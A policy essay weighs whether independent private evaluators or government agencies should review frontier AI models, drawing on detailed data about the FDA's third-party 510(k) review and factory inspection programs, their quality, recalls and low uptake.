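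The stronger objection is that an agency may not have enough experts. Some evidence suggests that governments can build this capacity when they try. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and is larger than the main nonprofit evaluators. China's state standards body has written specific tests for chatbots. According to Hadfield and Clark, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. These examples weaken the claim that only private bodies can write technical tests, though Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the Chinese rules affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

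The comparison with drugs also has limits. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval best fits particular uses of AI, such as a tool for diagnosing one disease. For a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to anticipate harms across a very wide range of uses. So even if regulators should control access to the market, they may not know what to test a frontier model for. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which considers risks across a whole system, may be a better guide for general-purpose models.

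### Private evidence and public decisions

Under a compromise, the government would set the scope of a review, accredited outsiders would test the model and examine the company, and officials would recheck a sample of the work before making the decision. The 510(k) program already has this basic structure, and the leading proposals for frontier AI include different parts of it.

Anthropic's proposal comes closest on final authority. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model fell short, its release "should be blocked or reversed".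 The Assembly committee quotes the essay in its analysis of SB 813.

A policy framework that Anthropic published alongside it gives the evaluators more independence than ordinary consultants have. They would see the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish their own assessment, including any disagreement. The government would write standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and provide or pool money so that no evaluator depended on one developer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules because it and its competitors would have to follow them. The AI Now Institute raised the same concern about an earlier licensing scheme that Microsoft had lobbied for, asking whether it would favor established companies.

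The FAA is also an awkward model for anyone who wants to delegate testing. It gradually let Boeing take over more of its own certification, until the company certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf perceived "undue pressure" from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Because those employees worked for the manufacturer, the case is better evidence about self-certification than about independent review. But it shows that an agency can keep its formal authority while losing the knowledge it needs to use it.

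The draft Great American AI Act would have a federal center license private IVOs, set their standards of practice and receive their findings on large developers. The center could refer problems to the Attorney General or to other agencies for enforcement. The IVOs would therefore supply evidence for possible legal action, whereas under a pre-release approval system an official would have to approve each model.

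Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for supervising the auditors. They argue that public reports can't establish whether a developer is safe, because much of the important information is secret for good reason. Auditors would therefore get access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They would assess the whole company, since a model can cause harm without going on sale. They would rate the confidence each report justified on a four-level scale. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but no one yet knows how to do such an audit.

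A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. It would be based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. It could offer higher pay than government agencies do, and it might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The government would have final approval of the standards, but the plan's main recommendations don't have officials approve each model, so public control would be weaker than under the 510(k) program or Amodei's proposal.

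The plan's list of contributors includes people from Fathom and from evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, although being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim. The list shows that supporters of IVOs and supporters of public oversight can agree that someone needs to watch the reviewers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors, in her case about the White House's AI accord. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain from a demanding accreditation system.

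Accreditation would also require officials to decide which evaluators to trust, and independence from AI companies may not be enough. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An administration that distrusts the movement could see these evaluators as partisan even if they have no financial stake in a developer.

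The USC Schaeffer Center's *Invest in FDA's Use and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the FDA consider a voluntary system of outside assessment based on some variation of third-party 510(k) review, though only for AI in medical products. The center concedes that the existing program has struggled to provide consistent, high-quality reviews or to reduce the agency's workload, but hopes that outside assessment could work as one of several equally usable options.

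Splitting the job between private evaluators and officials only helps if checking a review takes much less effort than doing one. If officials have to repeat most of the tests, they need the same staff as an agency that does everything itself. If they check too little, the private evaluator has made the decision in practice. This balance is harder to strike for AI models because they change after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want certificates to lapse or lose force when the facts behind them change. Officials who approve models one at a time might have to approve the same model repeatedly.

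### Objections from trade associations

The trade associations that the Assembly committee quoted against SB 813 objected to the kind of review the bill proposed, its timing, and the state's role in it. They didn't argue that private reviewers would favor their clients or that AI needs no outside review.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that California would add to a patchwork of state schemes. Ohio was considering its own version of IVOs and Connecticut was considering a pilot program, so a company might face conflicting definitions of best practice without any clear gain in safety. California was also negotiating separate audit rules in other bills. The California Chamber of Commerce attacked the standards commission that the Legislature later dropped, arguing that seven people couldn't understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field the commission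 would cover.

In a 2025 letter opposing the companion bill AB 1405, four business groups, including the Chamber and TechNet, went further. They called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked adequate standards and resources. They wanted auditors to have recognized credentials, duties of confidentiality and legal liability for misconduct. Read literally, their position is an argument for accreditation, but in practice it could also be an argument for waiting, because a profession has trouble growing before anyone has to hire it.

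The groups had reason to worry about the number of evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized evaluators and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Krywko also reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. But Brundage and colleagues note that in product safety, enough demand eventually produced large, competent testing laboratories, and legal requirements were often necessary to get every company to take part.

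Writers such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, oppose government-required review outright. They say that licensing, approval before sale and related mandates, including government-approved audits, would lead to "technological stagnation" and threaten American leadership in computing. Their case depends on delay doing more harm than review would prevent. If it does, requiring review could be a bad idea even with an excellent private reviewer, and the choice between private and public reviewers would matter much less.

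### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk the public should accept for faster progress. Much of the rest depends on factual questions, and the device programs have produced evidence on several of them.

1. **Quality.** Do outside reviewers do work as good as the agency's own? Supporters of delegation need them to, at least once they have training and enough cases. A split system can tolerate somewhat weaker reviewers, but loses its advantage if officials have to redo the work.
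2. **Uptake.** Will companies use outside reviewers when they have a choice? SB 813 depends on it. Hadfield and Clark would make review compulsory, while Miller and colleagues would send some devices to outsiders by default.
3. **Payment.** Does a reviewer go easier on a company that pays it, and can rules on fees and conflicts of interest prevent this? If they can, the main argument for a public reviewer loses much of its force. If they can't, pooled funding or a public agency becomes more attractive.
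4. **Final authority.** Does a public official with the last word catch mistakes that private reviewers miss? The official might instead add delay, or approve nearly everything.
5. **Reviewer shopping.** Do companies seek out the most lenient reviewer? Hadfield and Clark rely on the freedom to switch regulators to keep them efficient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.
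6. **Likeness to devices.** How closely does reviewing a frontier model resemble reviewing a medical device? A 510(k) reviewer compares a finished product with a predicate that the FDA already accepts. An AI evaluator may face a model with new abilities, no agreed standard of safety and another update due within weeks.

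## Quality: whether outside reviewers matched the FDA

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA in 2018, said that third-party reviews "must be equivalent in rigor and completeness" to the agency's, according to FDAnews' *FDA to Rely More on 510(k) Reviews Conducted by Third Parties*.

Public data provide three tests of whether outside reviewers matched the FDA: how often the agency agreed with their recommendations, how complete their reviews were on arrival at the agency, and how often the devices were later recalled. The FDA rarely overruled outside reviewers, but it put a sizable minority of their files on hold, and the devices they reviewed had somewhat more recalls. All three results are weaker evidence than they first appear.

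### Agreement with the FDA

The FDA's latest performance report shows that 205 third-party submissions from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 had closed by March 31, 2026. Reviewers had recommended that the FDA find every one of these devices substantially equivalent (SE). The FDA agreed in 175 cases and found nine devices not substantially equivalent (NSE). The other 21 submissions closed without a finding, and the report lists 16 as withdrawn, four as deleted and one as "other".

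Six months earlier, the totals for the same three years looked better for the reviewers. Of the 194 submissions finished by then, 170 were SE, five were NSE and 19 had closed some other way. Of the 11 that finished in the next six months, the FDA cleared only five and refused four. Slow submissions seem to fail much more often, so the first figures for any year overstate the clearance rate. All 28 submissions finished so far from fiscal 2026 were found SE, but another 15 are still pending.

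Outside reviewers recommended SE 205 times in a row, which looks like rubber-stamping. The FDA refuses about 4 percent of the submissions that manufacturers send it directly. If outside reviewers had judged similar files in the same way, they would have recommended NSE about eight times, and the chance of their never recommending it would have been roughly 1 in 4,000.

There are two innocent explanations, though. The first is that reviewers get manufacturers to fix their files before the FDA sees them. Suppose the maker of a surgical mask leaves out a test of fluid resistance. The reviewer asks for it, and the manufacturer runs the test. The FDA then receives a complete file with an SE recommendation, and its statistics don't show the original omission.

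The second is that the worst files may never reach the FDA. If a reviewer tells a manufacturer that its device and the predicate have different intended uses, the manufacturer gains little by having the reviewer forward an NSE recommendation. It can drop the project or start again with another predicate. The FDA counts only the files it receives, so a reviewer who turned away 50 hopeless files would have the same record as one who turned away none.

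A better test is to compare the outcomes of third-party files at the FDA with those of direct submissions. The figures for direct submissions come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), which runs to June 30, 2026. Both columns exclude pending submissions and include only files that passed an initial check that they were fit to review.

| Outcome, fiscal 2023–2025 | Through an outside reviewer | Directly to the FDA |
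|---|---|---|
| SE | 175 (85.4%) | 9,228 (84.6%) |
| NSE | 9 (4.4%) | 432 (4.0%) |
| Withdrawn, deleted or otherwise closed | 21 (10.2%) | 1,252 (11.5%) |
| Total finished | 205 | 10,912 |

The two columns are almost the same. Among cases that ended in a finding, the NSE rate was 4.9 percent for third-party files and 4.5 percent for direct ones. There is also no sign that third-party applicants avoided refusals by withdrawing more often.

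The FDA refused third-party files about as often as files that nobody had screened, which is a fairly disappointing result. An outside reviewer had already fully reviewed each third-party file against the FDA's criteria and concluded that the device should pass. If the reviewers' judgment matched the agency's, the FDA should have refused hardly any of these files.

The outside reviewers agreed with the FDA in 95.1 percent of findings. Someone who marked every direct submission "substantially equivalent" (SE) without reading it would have agreed in 95.5 percent. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a reviewer's skill from a 95 percent agreement rate, because nearly all submissions pass.

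These refusals don't show that the reviews were worthless. Outside reviewers may start with weaker files, for example because inexperienced manufacturers want more help than the FDA gives. The third-party NSE rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only nine refusals, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 9 percent. Refusal rates also vary widely by device type. In fiscal 2025 the FDA refused 13.5 percent of direct submissions for cardiovascular devices, but only about 2 percent across the five offices that handle surgical, neurological, orthopedic, diagnostic and radiological devices.

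A rate of 4.9 percent is a poor result if most third-party files belong to the easier categories, but it may be a good one if they belong to the harder ones. The FDA's performance report doesn't show which is the case, because it breaks results down by reviewer and not by device type. It also doesn't show which of the two busy reviewers is better. The FDA refused five of the 118 devices that Regulatory Technology Services had recommended and four of the 61 that Third Party Review Group had recommended, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

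The FDA's decision is also an imperfect standard for judging outside reviewers. FDA staff see the outside recommendation before they decide, and rejecting it means extra paperwork, so some of the agreement may come from deference. But the FDA's own reviews are also inconsistent. In its draft commitments for fiscal 2028 to 2032, the agency promises to make them more consistent between and within its offices. Two FDA teams would presumably sometimes decide the same file differently, and outside reviewers shouldn't be blamed for that share of the disagreement.

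### Holds

An outside reviewer can make the right recommendation even if the review is not thorough enough for the FDA to rely on. Publicly, this shows up as the FDA putting the submission on hold.

The FDA issued 19 holds on third-party files from each of the three fiscal years. The average rose from 0.25 holds per submission in fiscal 2023 to 0.28 in 2024 and 0.31 in 2025. I would not read much into that rise, since it happened only because the number of finished files fell.

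 The total number of holds is small, and it stayed the same each year.

The early figures are again too low. At the end of fiscal 2024, the FDA reported an average of 0.15 holds per submission for that year, and that figure has since nearly doubled. The first reported average for fiscal 2025 was 0.20.

At least 72 percent of the 205 third-party files got through without a hold. The FDA reports that direct submissions averaged 1.67 to 1.69 review cycles before a finding. If each extra cycle corresponds to one hold, that is about two holds for every three files, more than twice the third-party rate. This is probably the best evidence that outside reviews are useful, because the reviewers seem to answer many questions that FDA staff would otherwise have to ask. Part of the gap may exist because third-party files cover simpler devices, which raise fewer questions whoever reviews them.

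Still, a hold on a third-party file usually means that the FDA wanted something the outside reviewer hadn't obtained. In its 2018 plan for the program, *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews*, the FDA expected such requests to be "rare", but it made more than one for every four files.

### The effort to end re-review

Holds also don't show when FDA staff repeat a whole review without asking anyone a question. This is the more wasteful problem, because the outside review then saves the agency little or nothing. In the 2018 plan, the FDA admitted that re-review had been routine for many types of devices and had kept the program from fulfilling its purpose.

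The FDA blamed two things. One was the list of eligible devices. Until 2017, criteria in the law fixed that list, so outsiders could review some complex devices that suited the program badly, while some simple ones were off limits. The other was that outside reviewers lacked resources that FDA staff took for granted:

- confidential databases on the history of earlier devices, which point reviewers to features that have caused trouble before
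- the agency's internal training program for reviewers
- templates that prompt for the right information about each type of device
- experienced colleagues who can answer questions informally

The FDA could offer outside reviewers training, templates, edited examples of past reviews and a quicker way to put questions to its experts, but it could not give them the confidential data in other companies' files. An outside reviewer as capable as an FDA reviewer may therefore still miss a problem that the agency knows about from those files.

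The plan also included a sensible method, borrowed from factory quality control, for deciding when to trust a reviewer. The FDA would first re-review everything from a new individual reviewer. Once a set number of reviews had matched its own standard, it would accept the next few without repeating them, then audit one after the decision. The gap between audits would grow as the reviewer's record improved. After a bad result, the FDA could go back to re-reviewing all of that reviewer's work. FDA staff would also consider the record of the reviewer's organization, the type of device, any unusual features, and the manufacturer's history.

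The target was for at least 85 percent of third-party submissions to need no substantive re-review by the end of fiscal 2021. The quarterly performance reports give no re-review rate, so they can't show whether the FDA met the target. In 2018 the agency was still considering how to collect data on re-review from its own staff.

The FDA's draft for 2028 to 2032 repeats the promise made in 2017 and 2022, but calls it an "objective" and sets no percentage or deadline. The activities under it are mostly familiar: training, audits, retraining, and published performance figures.

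An outside assessment by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton was more favorable. According to the FDA, the firm found that the agency had met the relevant 2017 commitments except for one draft guidance on software. But an agency can write a plan and train people, as promised, without achieving the plan's purpose.

Miller and colleagues think matters got worse during the pandemic. They report that re-reviews became more common in 2021 and 2022, and note that the share of third-party submissions awaiting a final decision rose from zero in fiscal years 2018 to 2020 to 8 percent in 2021 and 30 percent in 2022. Re-review may well have increased, but the pending share is weak evidence of it. The figures come from a report that the FDA updated in November 2021, when the newest submissions had only just arrived. Many of the newest submissions are still pending at the end of every year. For example,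 22 percent of fiscal 2024 submissions were pending when that year ended, but only 1 percent were by March 2026.

There are some recent signs that the FDA trusts outside reviewers' work. By March 2026, the agency had decided ten of Third Party Review Group's submissions from that fiscal year, with a median FDA review time of one day. Staff probably could not have repeated a full review in that time. The median for Regulatory Technology Services was 28 days, which is long enough to repeat one. Both medians may change as slower files finish.

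Some patient advocates don't want re-review to end. The USA Patient Network called the 2018 proposal "yet another step back" from the standards of safety and effectiveness, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA answered similar criticism by insisting that outside reviews are equivalent to those by its own staff, according to RAPS's *FDA Addresses Questions on 510(k) Third-Party Review Program*. Equivalence was the program's aim, but the agency had just explained in its own plan why outside reviews often fell short of it. If outside reviews are weaker, re-review protects patients but the program saves little work, so the FDA can only get the savings safely by improving the reviews first.

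### Recalls

The main evidence on whether the devices are safe comes from *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (2011), which the physician William Maisel wrote for the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises on health policy. Maisel combined FDA records of 510(k) clearances from 1996 to 2009 with records of recalls from 2003 to 2009. Over those seven years, recalls affected 3,132 different 510(k)s.

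Outside reviewers had handled 9.9 percent of the 510(k)s with a recall and 7.3 percent of those without one. These figures are easy to misread. They do not mean that 9.9 percent of third-party devices had a recall. To compare the risks, we can calculate an odds ratio:

(9.9 ÷ 90.1) ÷ (7.3 ÷ 92.7) ≈ 0.110 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 1.4

This odds ratio compares the odds of third-party review for devices with and without recalls, but it also equals the ratio of the odds of a recall for third-party and directly reviewed devices. If *a* and *c* are the numbers of third-party devices with and without recalls, and *b* and *d* are the same counts for directly reviewed devices, then (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) and (*a*/*c*) ÷ (*b*/*d*) both equal *ad*/*bc*. So the odds of a recall were about 1.4 times as high for devices that had gone through an outside reviewer. For example, if 7 percent of directly reviewed devices had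 a recall, about 9.5 percent of third-party devices would have one.

Maisel's comparison doesn't show that the reviewers caused this difference, because it doesn't adjust for the type of device, and some types have far more recalls than others. The office responsible for diagnostic tests had cleared 32.1 percent of the 510(k)s with recalls and 23.0 percent of the rest. Radiology devices made up 17.8 percent of the first group and 10.1 percent of the second, while dental devices made up 1.8 and 8.9 percent. If outside reviewers handled a lot of diagnostic tests and few dental devices, they would have a worse recall record even if their work was identical to the FDA's.

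We can estimate how much of the gap this could explain. Diagnostics made up 32.1 percent of 510(k)s with recalls and 23.0 percent of those without, a ratio of 1.40. For all other devices, the ratio was 0.88 (67.9 ÷ 77.0). Suppose the choice of reviewer made no difference among diagnostics or among other devices. If half of the third-party devices without recalls were diagnostics, the third-party share of 510(k)s with recalls would be 7.3 × (0.5 × 1.40 + 0.5 × 0.88), or 8.3 percent. The table shows the results for other hypothetical mixes.

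| Assumed mix of third-party devices without recalls | Expected third-party share among 510(k)s with recalls |
|---|---|
| Same as for all devices | 7.3% |
| 50% diagnostics, 50% other | 8.3% |
| 50% diagnostics, 30% radiology, 20% other | 10.0% |
| 92% diagnostics, 8% other | 9.9% |
| *Maisel's actual figure* | *9.9%* |

Diagnostics alone could account for the whole gap only if outside reviewers handled almost nothing else, which seems unlikely. If they handled many diagnostic and radiology devices, the two together would easily account for it. This assumes the two groups are separate, but they may overlap, because Maisel took one from a list of FDA offices and the other from a list of advisory committees. When the FDA began developing training for common third-party devices in 2018, it started with radiography, which hints that radiology was a large part of the program, at least in later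 years.

Other differences would hide poor reviewing by third parties. The law keeps life-sustaining devices out of the third-party program, and these are recalled more often than other devices. They made up 8.5 percent of Maisel's 510(k)s with recalls and 3.2 percent of the others. The devices that the FDA reviewed directly therefore include a risky group that third parties did not review. If we remove that group and assume that it contained no third-party files, the odds ratio rises from 1.4 to about 1.5. So a proper adjustment might or might not shrink the gap.

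Third-party devices may also have had less time to fail than the others, because use of outside reviewers peaked in 2008. A device cleared in 2009 had at most a year to develop a problem before Maisel's data ended, while one cleared in 2003 had at least six.

Even a perfectly adjusted recall rate would be an imprecise measure of review quality. Maisel found that 28.4 percent of recalls came from design problems, which a reviewer might spot in the file. Another 64 percent came from manufacturing processes, materials and components, badly controlled changes, or employee mistakes. A 510(k) reviewer, whether from the FDA or outside it, doesn't inspect the factory and would miss most of these. Recalls also vary in seriousness, and companies sometimes issue them when the chance of a malfunction is below 1 percent.

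Finally, the FDA itself had cleared every third-party device in the data. If outside reviewers did let more bad devices through, FDA staff failed to stop them. The recall figures therefore reflect the whole arrangement, including the agency's final check, and are weak evidence of how outside reviewers would perform without that check.

A larger and more recent study doesn't resolve the question, because it examined the predicates that manufacturers cited and not who reviewed the submissions. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4 percent had a serious or moderately serious recall by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none.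 Devices that cited more predicates were also recalled more often. Comparisons of reviewers should account for both factors, since a reviewer whose submissions cite more predicates with ongoing recalls would tend to have more recalls even if its reviews were equally good.

### What a fair comparison would need

A better recall study would compare devices of the same narrow type, cleared in the same year and followed for the same length of time. It would exclude everything that outside reviewers weren't allowed to review, separate design faults from manufacturing faults, and adjust for predicates and submission type. Special 510(k)s, which cover changes to a manufacturer's own device, made up 34.2 percent of the 510(k)s with recalls in Maisel's data and 22.3 percent of the rest.

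The program now handles too few devices for such a study to work on recent ones. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the recall rate from 7 to 9.5 percent, researchers would need roughly a thousand devices reviewed by third parties, or about 14 years' worth at the recent pace. Devices from the 2000s would be better to study because outsiders reviewed far more submissions then.

Even after adjustment, manufacturers who choose an outside reviewer may differ from the rest in ways that no database records. The FDA could avoid this problem by randomly assigning willing manufacturers to outside or internal review.

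It could learn more, and sooner, if both kinds of reviewer judged the same files without seeing each other's conclusions. A second FDA reviewer should judge them too, to show how often the agency's own staff disagree. The sample would need plenty of submissions that deserve an NSE finding, such as old ones that the FDA refused, with the outcomes removed. Outside reviewers have recommended SE in every finished case since fiscal 2023, so the public record has no example of one recommending that the FDA reject a device.

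## Uptake: why few manufacturers used the programs

The FDA's pilot of third-party review received three submissions in its first six months. The agency thought the outside reviewers could handle up to 1,500 a year, according to *FDA's Third-Party Pilot in Need of Submissions* (1997), an article in MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers. Submissions later grew to about 300 a year, then fell by more than three-quarters. The companion program for factory inspections produced only five in almost four years.

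### The rise and fall of third-party review

The pilot opened in August 1996 to relieve a shortage of FDA review capacity that had partly eased by then. The FDA's device budget had shrunk in the 1990s and reviews had slowed, as Stigi and Rudolph (2005) explain in a published debate between an FDA official and a private reviewer. But in June 1996 a trade association warned the FDA that the agency was already meeting its 90-day target for most of the eligible devices. The FDA also charged nothing for its own reviews at the time, while manufacturers had to pay outside reviewers.

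Makers of more complex devices faced longer waits and were more interested in third-party review, but many of their devices weren't eligible. Other manufacturers told MD+DI that they doubted whether outside reviewers understood their technology. The shorter review times didn't persuade them. RDD Consultants completed two of the first three reviews, and those files took 51 days in all, including the FDA's part, while comparable submissions sent directly to the FDA took a little over 100.

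By October 1998 the FDA had received 32 files. It was about to open the permanent program and expected 35 reviewers to handle four files each per year, for a total of 140.

Volume eventually passed that forecast. Rechen reported about 300 third-party files in fiscal 2008, or 8 percent of all 510(k) submissions. Miller and colleagues put the 2008 share at 9.3 percent, which they call the peak, and report that it had dropped to 2.4 percent by 2020.

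The decline has continued. The FDA accepted 77 third-party files in fiscal 2023, 68 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. It received 4,151 510(k) submissions in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a fact sheet on its draft agreement with industry. The third-party share was about 1.6 percent. The FDA accepted another 43 files in the first half of fiscal 2026, a faster pace but still well short of the 140 a year it expected in 1998.

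These shares somewhat understate manufacturers' interest, because many of the 4,151 devices weren't eligible. But even if only a quarter were, outside reviewers would have received about 6 percent of the eligible files.

### What a manufacturer pays and how long it waits

Suppose a company has a new surgical mask ready to submit in December 2026. If it submits directly to the FDA, it pays the fiscal 2027 user fee of $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. If it uses an outside reviewer, it pays the reviewer a negotiated price and owes the FDA no fee for the submission.

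| | Outside reviewer | Directly to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| FDA user fee | None | $28,653 |
| FDA user fee, small business | None | $7,163 |
| Reviewer's price | Negotiated | None |
| Average total time | 128 days (files from fiscal 2025) | About 156 days (first half of 2026) |

A third-party review saves a manufacturer money only if the reviewer charges less than the FDA's user fee. That leaves reviewers a fairly wide margin with large companies but little with small ones. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the small-business fee of $7,163 would pay for about 48 hours of work, which has to cover a full review, a second person's check and any later questions from the FDA. Small businesses made 51 percent of 510(k) submissions in fiscal 2025, so about half of the market has little or no financial reason to use a third-party reviewer. The potential savings will probably shrink further, because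 the FDA plans to cut its 510(k) fee in fiscal 2028 and to offer reductions and waivers to qualifying US small businesses.

The case for speed is also weaker than it looks. The average time from an outside reviewer receiving a file to the FDA's decision fell from 158 days for files from fiscal 2023 to 149 for those from 2024 and, so far, 128 for those from 2025. The median was almost unchanged, at 109 days for 2023 and 108 for 2025. Most of the apparent improvement in the average comes from having fewer very slow files, and some slow files from 2025 may be missing from the data because they are still under review.

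MedTech Dive, citing the investment bank BTIG, reported in July 2026 that direct submissions took about 156 days on average to clear in the first half of the year. That is 28 days longer than the outside route. But the direct average includes complicated devices that outside reviewers are not allowed to review, and a surgical mask submitted directly would probably clear faster than average. A comparison of similar devices might show no advantage for the outside route.

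The advantage was much larger in the program's early years. The Gray Sheet's *FDA's Third-Party Review Program*, an undated trade newsletter article, quotes Rechen as saying that third-party files were being cleared at more than three times the rate of comparable direct ones. The ratio is now about 1.2 to 1, and that comparison overstates the outside reviewers' advantage. The FDA's target for the average direct 510(k) falls from 128 days in fiscal 2028 to 112 in fiscal 2032. If the FDA met the new target, the remaining advantage would disappear, but it missed its target for fiscal 2024.

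A manufacturer planning a launch also cares about the worst case. Of the third-party files from fiscal 2023 that ended in a finding, a quarter took 55 days or less, a quarter took 214 days or more, and one took 743 days.

### The inspection program

Congress had a better reason to delegate factory inspections than file reviews, because the FDA was badly behind on inspections. The law required the agency to inspect US factories that made class II or class III devices every two years. FDA officials estimated that it inspected class II factories every five years and class III factories every three. Foreign factories, which had no such deadline, could expect an inspection every 27 years for class II and every six for class III.

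The Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act of 2002 required the FDA to accredit private inspectors. The resulting Accredited Persons Inspection Program was voluntary. Manufacturers could ask for an accredited organization to do their routine inspection if they sold, or planned to sell, a device both in the US and abroad, and if their last inspection had not led to an official warning. The manufacturer paid for the inspection, and the organization sent its report to the FDA, which decided whether the factory complied.

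The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, followed the program from the start. Plenty of organizations were willing to do inspections. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2007), 23 applied and the FDA accredited 17, one of which soon withdrew. In the first year, the FDA had to turn away four qualified applicants because the law capped accreditations at 15. Foreign governments had already authorized all the accredited organizations to do similar inspections.

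Very few manufacturers hired accredited organizations for inspections. In March 2004, the FDA cleared the first organization to inspect alone. By October 2006, accredited organizations had carried out two independent inspections. Testifying for GAO, Crosse (2008), in *Medical Devices*, put the total at five by January 2008. A separate pilot, in which one inspection would satisfy both the US and Canada, had added two more. By May, Crosse told another subcommittee, the main program had gained one more foreign inspection.

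Training was also an obstacle. Each inspector had to complete three joint inspections with FDA staff before working alone, and too few manufacturers volunteered to host them. Some people GAO interviewed guessed that manufacturers expected a trainee and an FDA official to be especially thorough in front of each other. Scheduling was also difficult, because the FDA usually gave about a week's notice and the trainees often had other commitments. By January 2008, only eight of the 16 organizations had anyone cleared to work alone, and the program had produced 44 training inspections but only five independent ones.

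But training can't be the whole explanation, because eight cleared organizations could have done far more than five inspections. GAO asked FDA officials, four accredited organizations, three trade associations and six manufacturers what else might explain the low uptake. The sample was small, and GAO presented the answers as possible reasons, not measured causes.

The main attractions were convenience and fewer visits. A manufacturer could schedule a private inspection months ahead, for a time when its quality managers would be available. A single inspection might also satisfy several countries, and one of the first two covered the requirements of the US, the EU and Canada.

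The drawbacks were larger. An FDA inspection cost the manufacturer nothing. Some manufacturers doubted that a private inspector could combine several countries' requirements, and one said that its usual inspector had refused to try. They also worried that the FDA might read the private report and send its own inspectors anyway.

The most serious drawback was that joining the program meant paying for an earlier inspection and risking regulatory action if it went badly. A manufacturer that did not join might not be inspected for five or six years. One industry representative asked GAO why a company would request and pay for an inspection that could lead the FDA to close it down.

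### One audit for several regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program was built around the most attractive part of the earlier scheme. An accredited organization does one audit that covers the requirements of all the participating regulators. According to the FDA's *Third-Party Inspection (Devices)*, a pilot ran from 2014 to 2016, the program's international governing body judged the approach viable, and the program has been fully operational since January 2017. The FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections.

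A company that sells in several countries already has to pay for audits, so adding the FDA's requirements to them costs relatively little and avoids a separate visit. In this program, the regulators agreed in advance that inspectors could combine requirements, whereas the older program left that decision to each inspector.

Some manufacturers also joined because they had to. From 2019, Canada required manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to have a Single Audit certificate to sell there, and they could then use the same audit in the US. Participation since 2019 is therefore poor evidence that manufacturers will volunteer for private inspection. It does suggest that one country's requirement can create demand for a program that remains optional elsewhere.

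### Testing the explanations

Narrow eligibility helps to explain why the original pilot received only three files, but it explains much less of what followed. The FDA told GAO that accredited organizations could have done at most 277 of the inspections it carried out itself between March 2004 and October 2006. Accredited organizations did two. Even if only a tenth of the 277 inspections were at factories that sold devices abroad, as the rules required, the FDA would still have done at least nine in ten of the eligible inspections. Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 2007, but five months into 2008 the program was still almost unused.

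Cost may explain the program's growth, but it doesn't explain the recent decline. Congress introduced user fees for device reviews in 2002, which ended free direct review, and third-party files peaked six years later. The full FDA fee for a 510(k) then rose 31 percent, from $19,870 in fiscal 2023 to $26,067 in fiscal 2026. That should have sent more manufacturers to outside reviewers, but those reviewers received fewer files in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Reviewers may have raised their prices too, but more likely, most manufacturers don't choose on price. A few thousand dollars matters little if a bad choice of reviewer delays a product by several months.

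Manufacturers' clearest complaint now is duplicated work. In the talks on the 2028–2032 agreement, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked for reforms to end re-review, according to the FDA's minutes. In 1997 the association complained mainly about price and eligibility. Still, re-review probably harms the FDA more than the manufacturer. If agency staff repeat a review within 30 days and ask no questions, the agency has wasted work but the manufacturer has lost little time. Most of the delay comes in the outside reviewer's first stage, before the FDA sees the file.

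Fear of scrutiny best explains the difference in uptake between the two programs. A manufacturer of a new class II device usually can't avoid a 510(k) review and can only choose who does the first part. At the peak, about one in 12 chose an outside reviewer. Manufacturers could often avoid an inspection for years, however, and almost none asked for one. The programs differed in other ways, including how much training reviewers needed, but those differences don't easily explain a gap between 300 files a year and about one inspection a year.

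Reviewers got too little business, which is probably why file review never recovered. In 1998 the FDA forecast four files per reviewer, already too few for anyone to become good at the work. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Pilots Expansion Of Third-Party Review To Devices Without Guidance* reported that only six of the 12 accredited reviewers had handled the three files they needed to qualify for a wider range of devices. FDAnews' *FDA Reports Underused Third Party Review Program for 510(k)s* (2018) found that one organization had 11 accepted files and the other six had seven between them. Rechen's training presentation sensibly advised manufacturers to think twice about a reviewer that lacked relevant experience, but if every manufacturer follows that advice, new reviewers can't get the experience.

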